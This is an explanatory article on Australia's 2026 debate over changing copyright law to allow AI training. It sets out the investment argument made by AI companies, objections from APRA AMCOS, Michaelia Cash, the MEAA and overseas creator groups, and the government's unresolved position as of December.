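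The case for the plan is largely about investment and practicality. No company can negotiate separately with every Australian who has published something, and a deal through a collecting society could bring money to people who would otherwise get none. Since Australian law does not govern copying abroad, a refusal may send the training elsewhere. OpenAI's head of global policy, Ann O'Leary, reportedly said the company "isn't ready" to discuss training models in Australia until it gets past the copyright barriers. Anthropic has agreed to lease part of a proposed data centre in Queensland, but unless the law changes, it is expected to run its models there and train them elsewhere.

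Dean Ormston, who heads the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, rejected this argument. He said investment conditional on a country rewriting its property law was not investment, and that AI companies should name what they need and negotiate a price. The investment claim deserves some scepticism, since O'Leary's company would gain from the change, and a company that says it will go elsewhere may be bargaining. But Ormston's alternative depends on AI companies wanting to train in Australia enough to pay for it.

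Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, called the plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". She is right that rights holders would have to act to keep their works out, but her description is inaccurate about payment. A plain exception requires no payment, whereas both options require companies to make deals. Rights holders can ask for a good price when they are able to refuse. Under the first option, however, once a company had signed with enough of them, it could use the works of everyone who had neither signed nor opted out. Small publishers and individual artists would therefore have less to bargain with.

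ArtsHub's *An opt‑out system for AI companies to access creative works* (2026) objects on principle, arguing that an opt-out impedes creators' rights by forcing them to act to protect what is already theirs. One of the musicians at the 2025 Senate hearing raised a related practical objection, that an opt-out would set individual artists against billion-dollar companies.

The creative workers' union, the MEAA, was also angry about the process. In VicNews' *Opt in to opt out?* (2026), it criticised the government for meeting senior OpenAI and Anthropic executives days after the leak. Opposition then came from overseas, because the change could also affect foreign authors. All 23 members of Britain's Creators' Rights Alliance wrote to the government in October, as the alliance announced in *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026). An American campaign, The Authors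 Guild's *Australia May Legalize AI Training on Your Books* (2026), told writers that the government had announced plans for legislation. This was firmer than the government's own statement in September that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have both control and compensation.

UNSW's *Copyright Plus proposes a fairer deal for creators* (2026) presented a compromise in late October, a framework meant to improve creators' position without trying to reverse the spread of AI. In early December the government had still not announced a final choice, so the existing rules on permission and fair dealing continued to apply to AI training in Australia.
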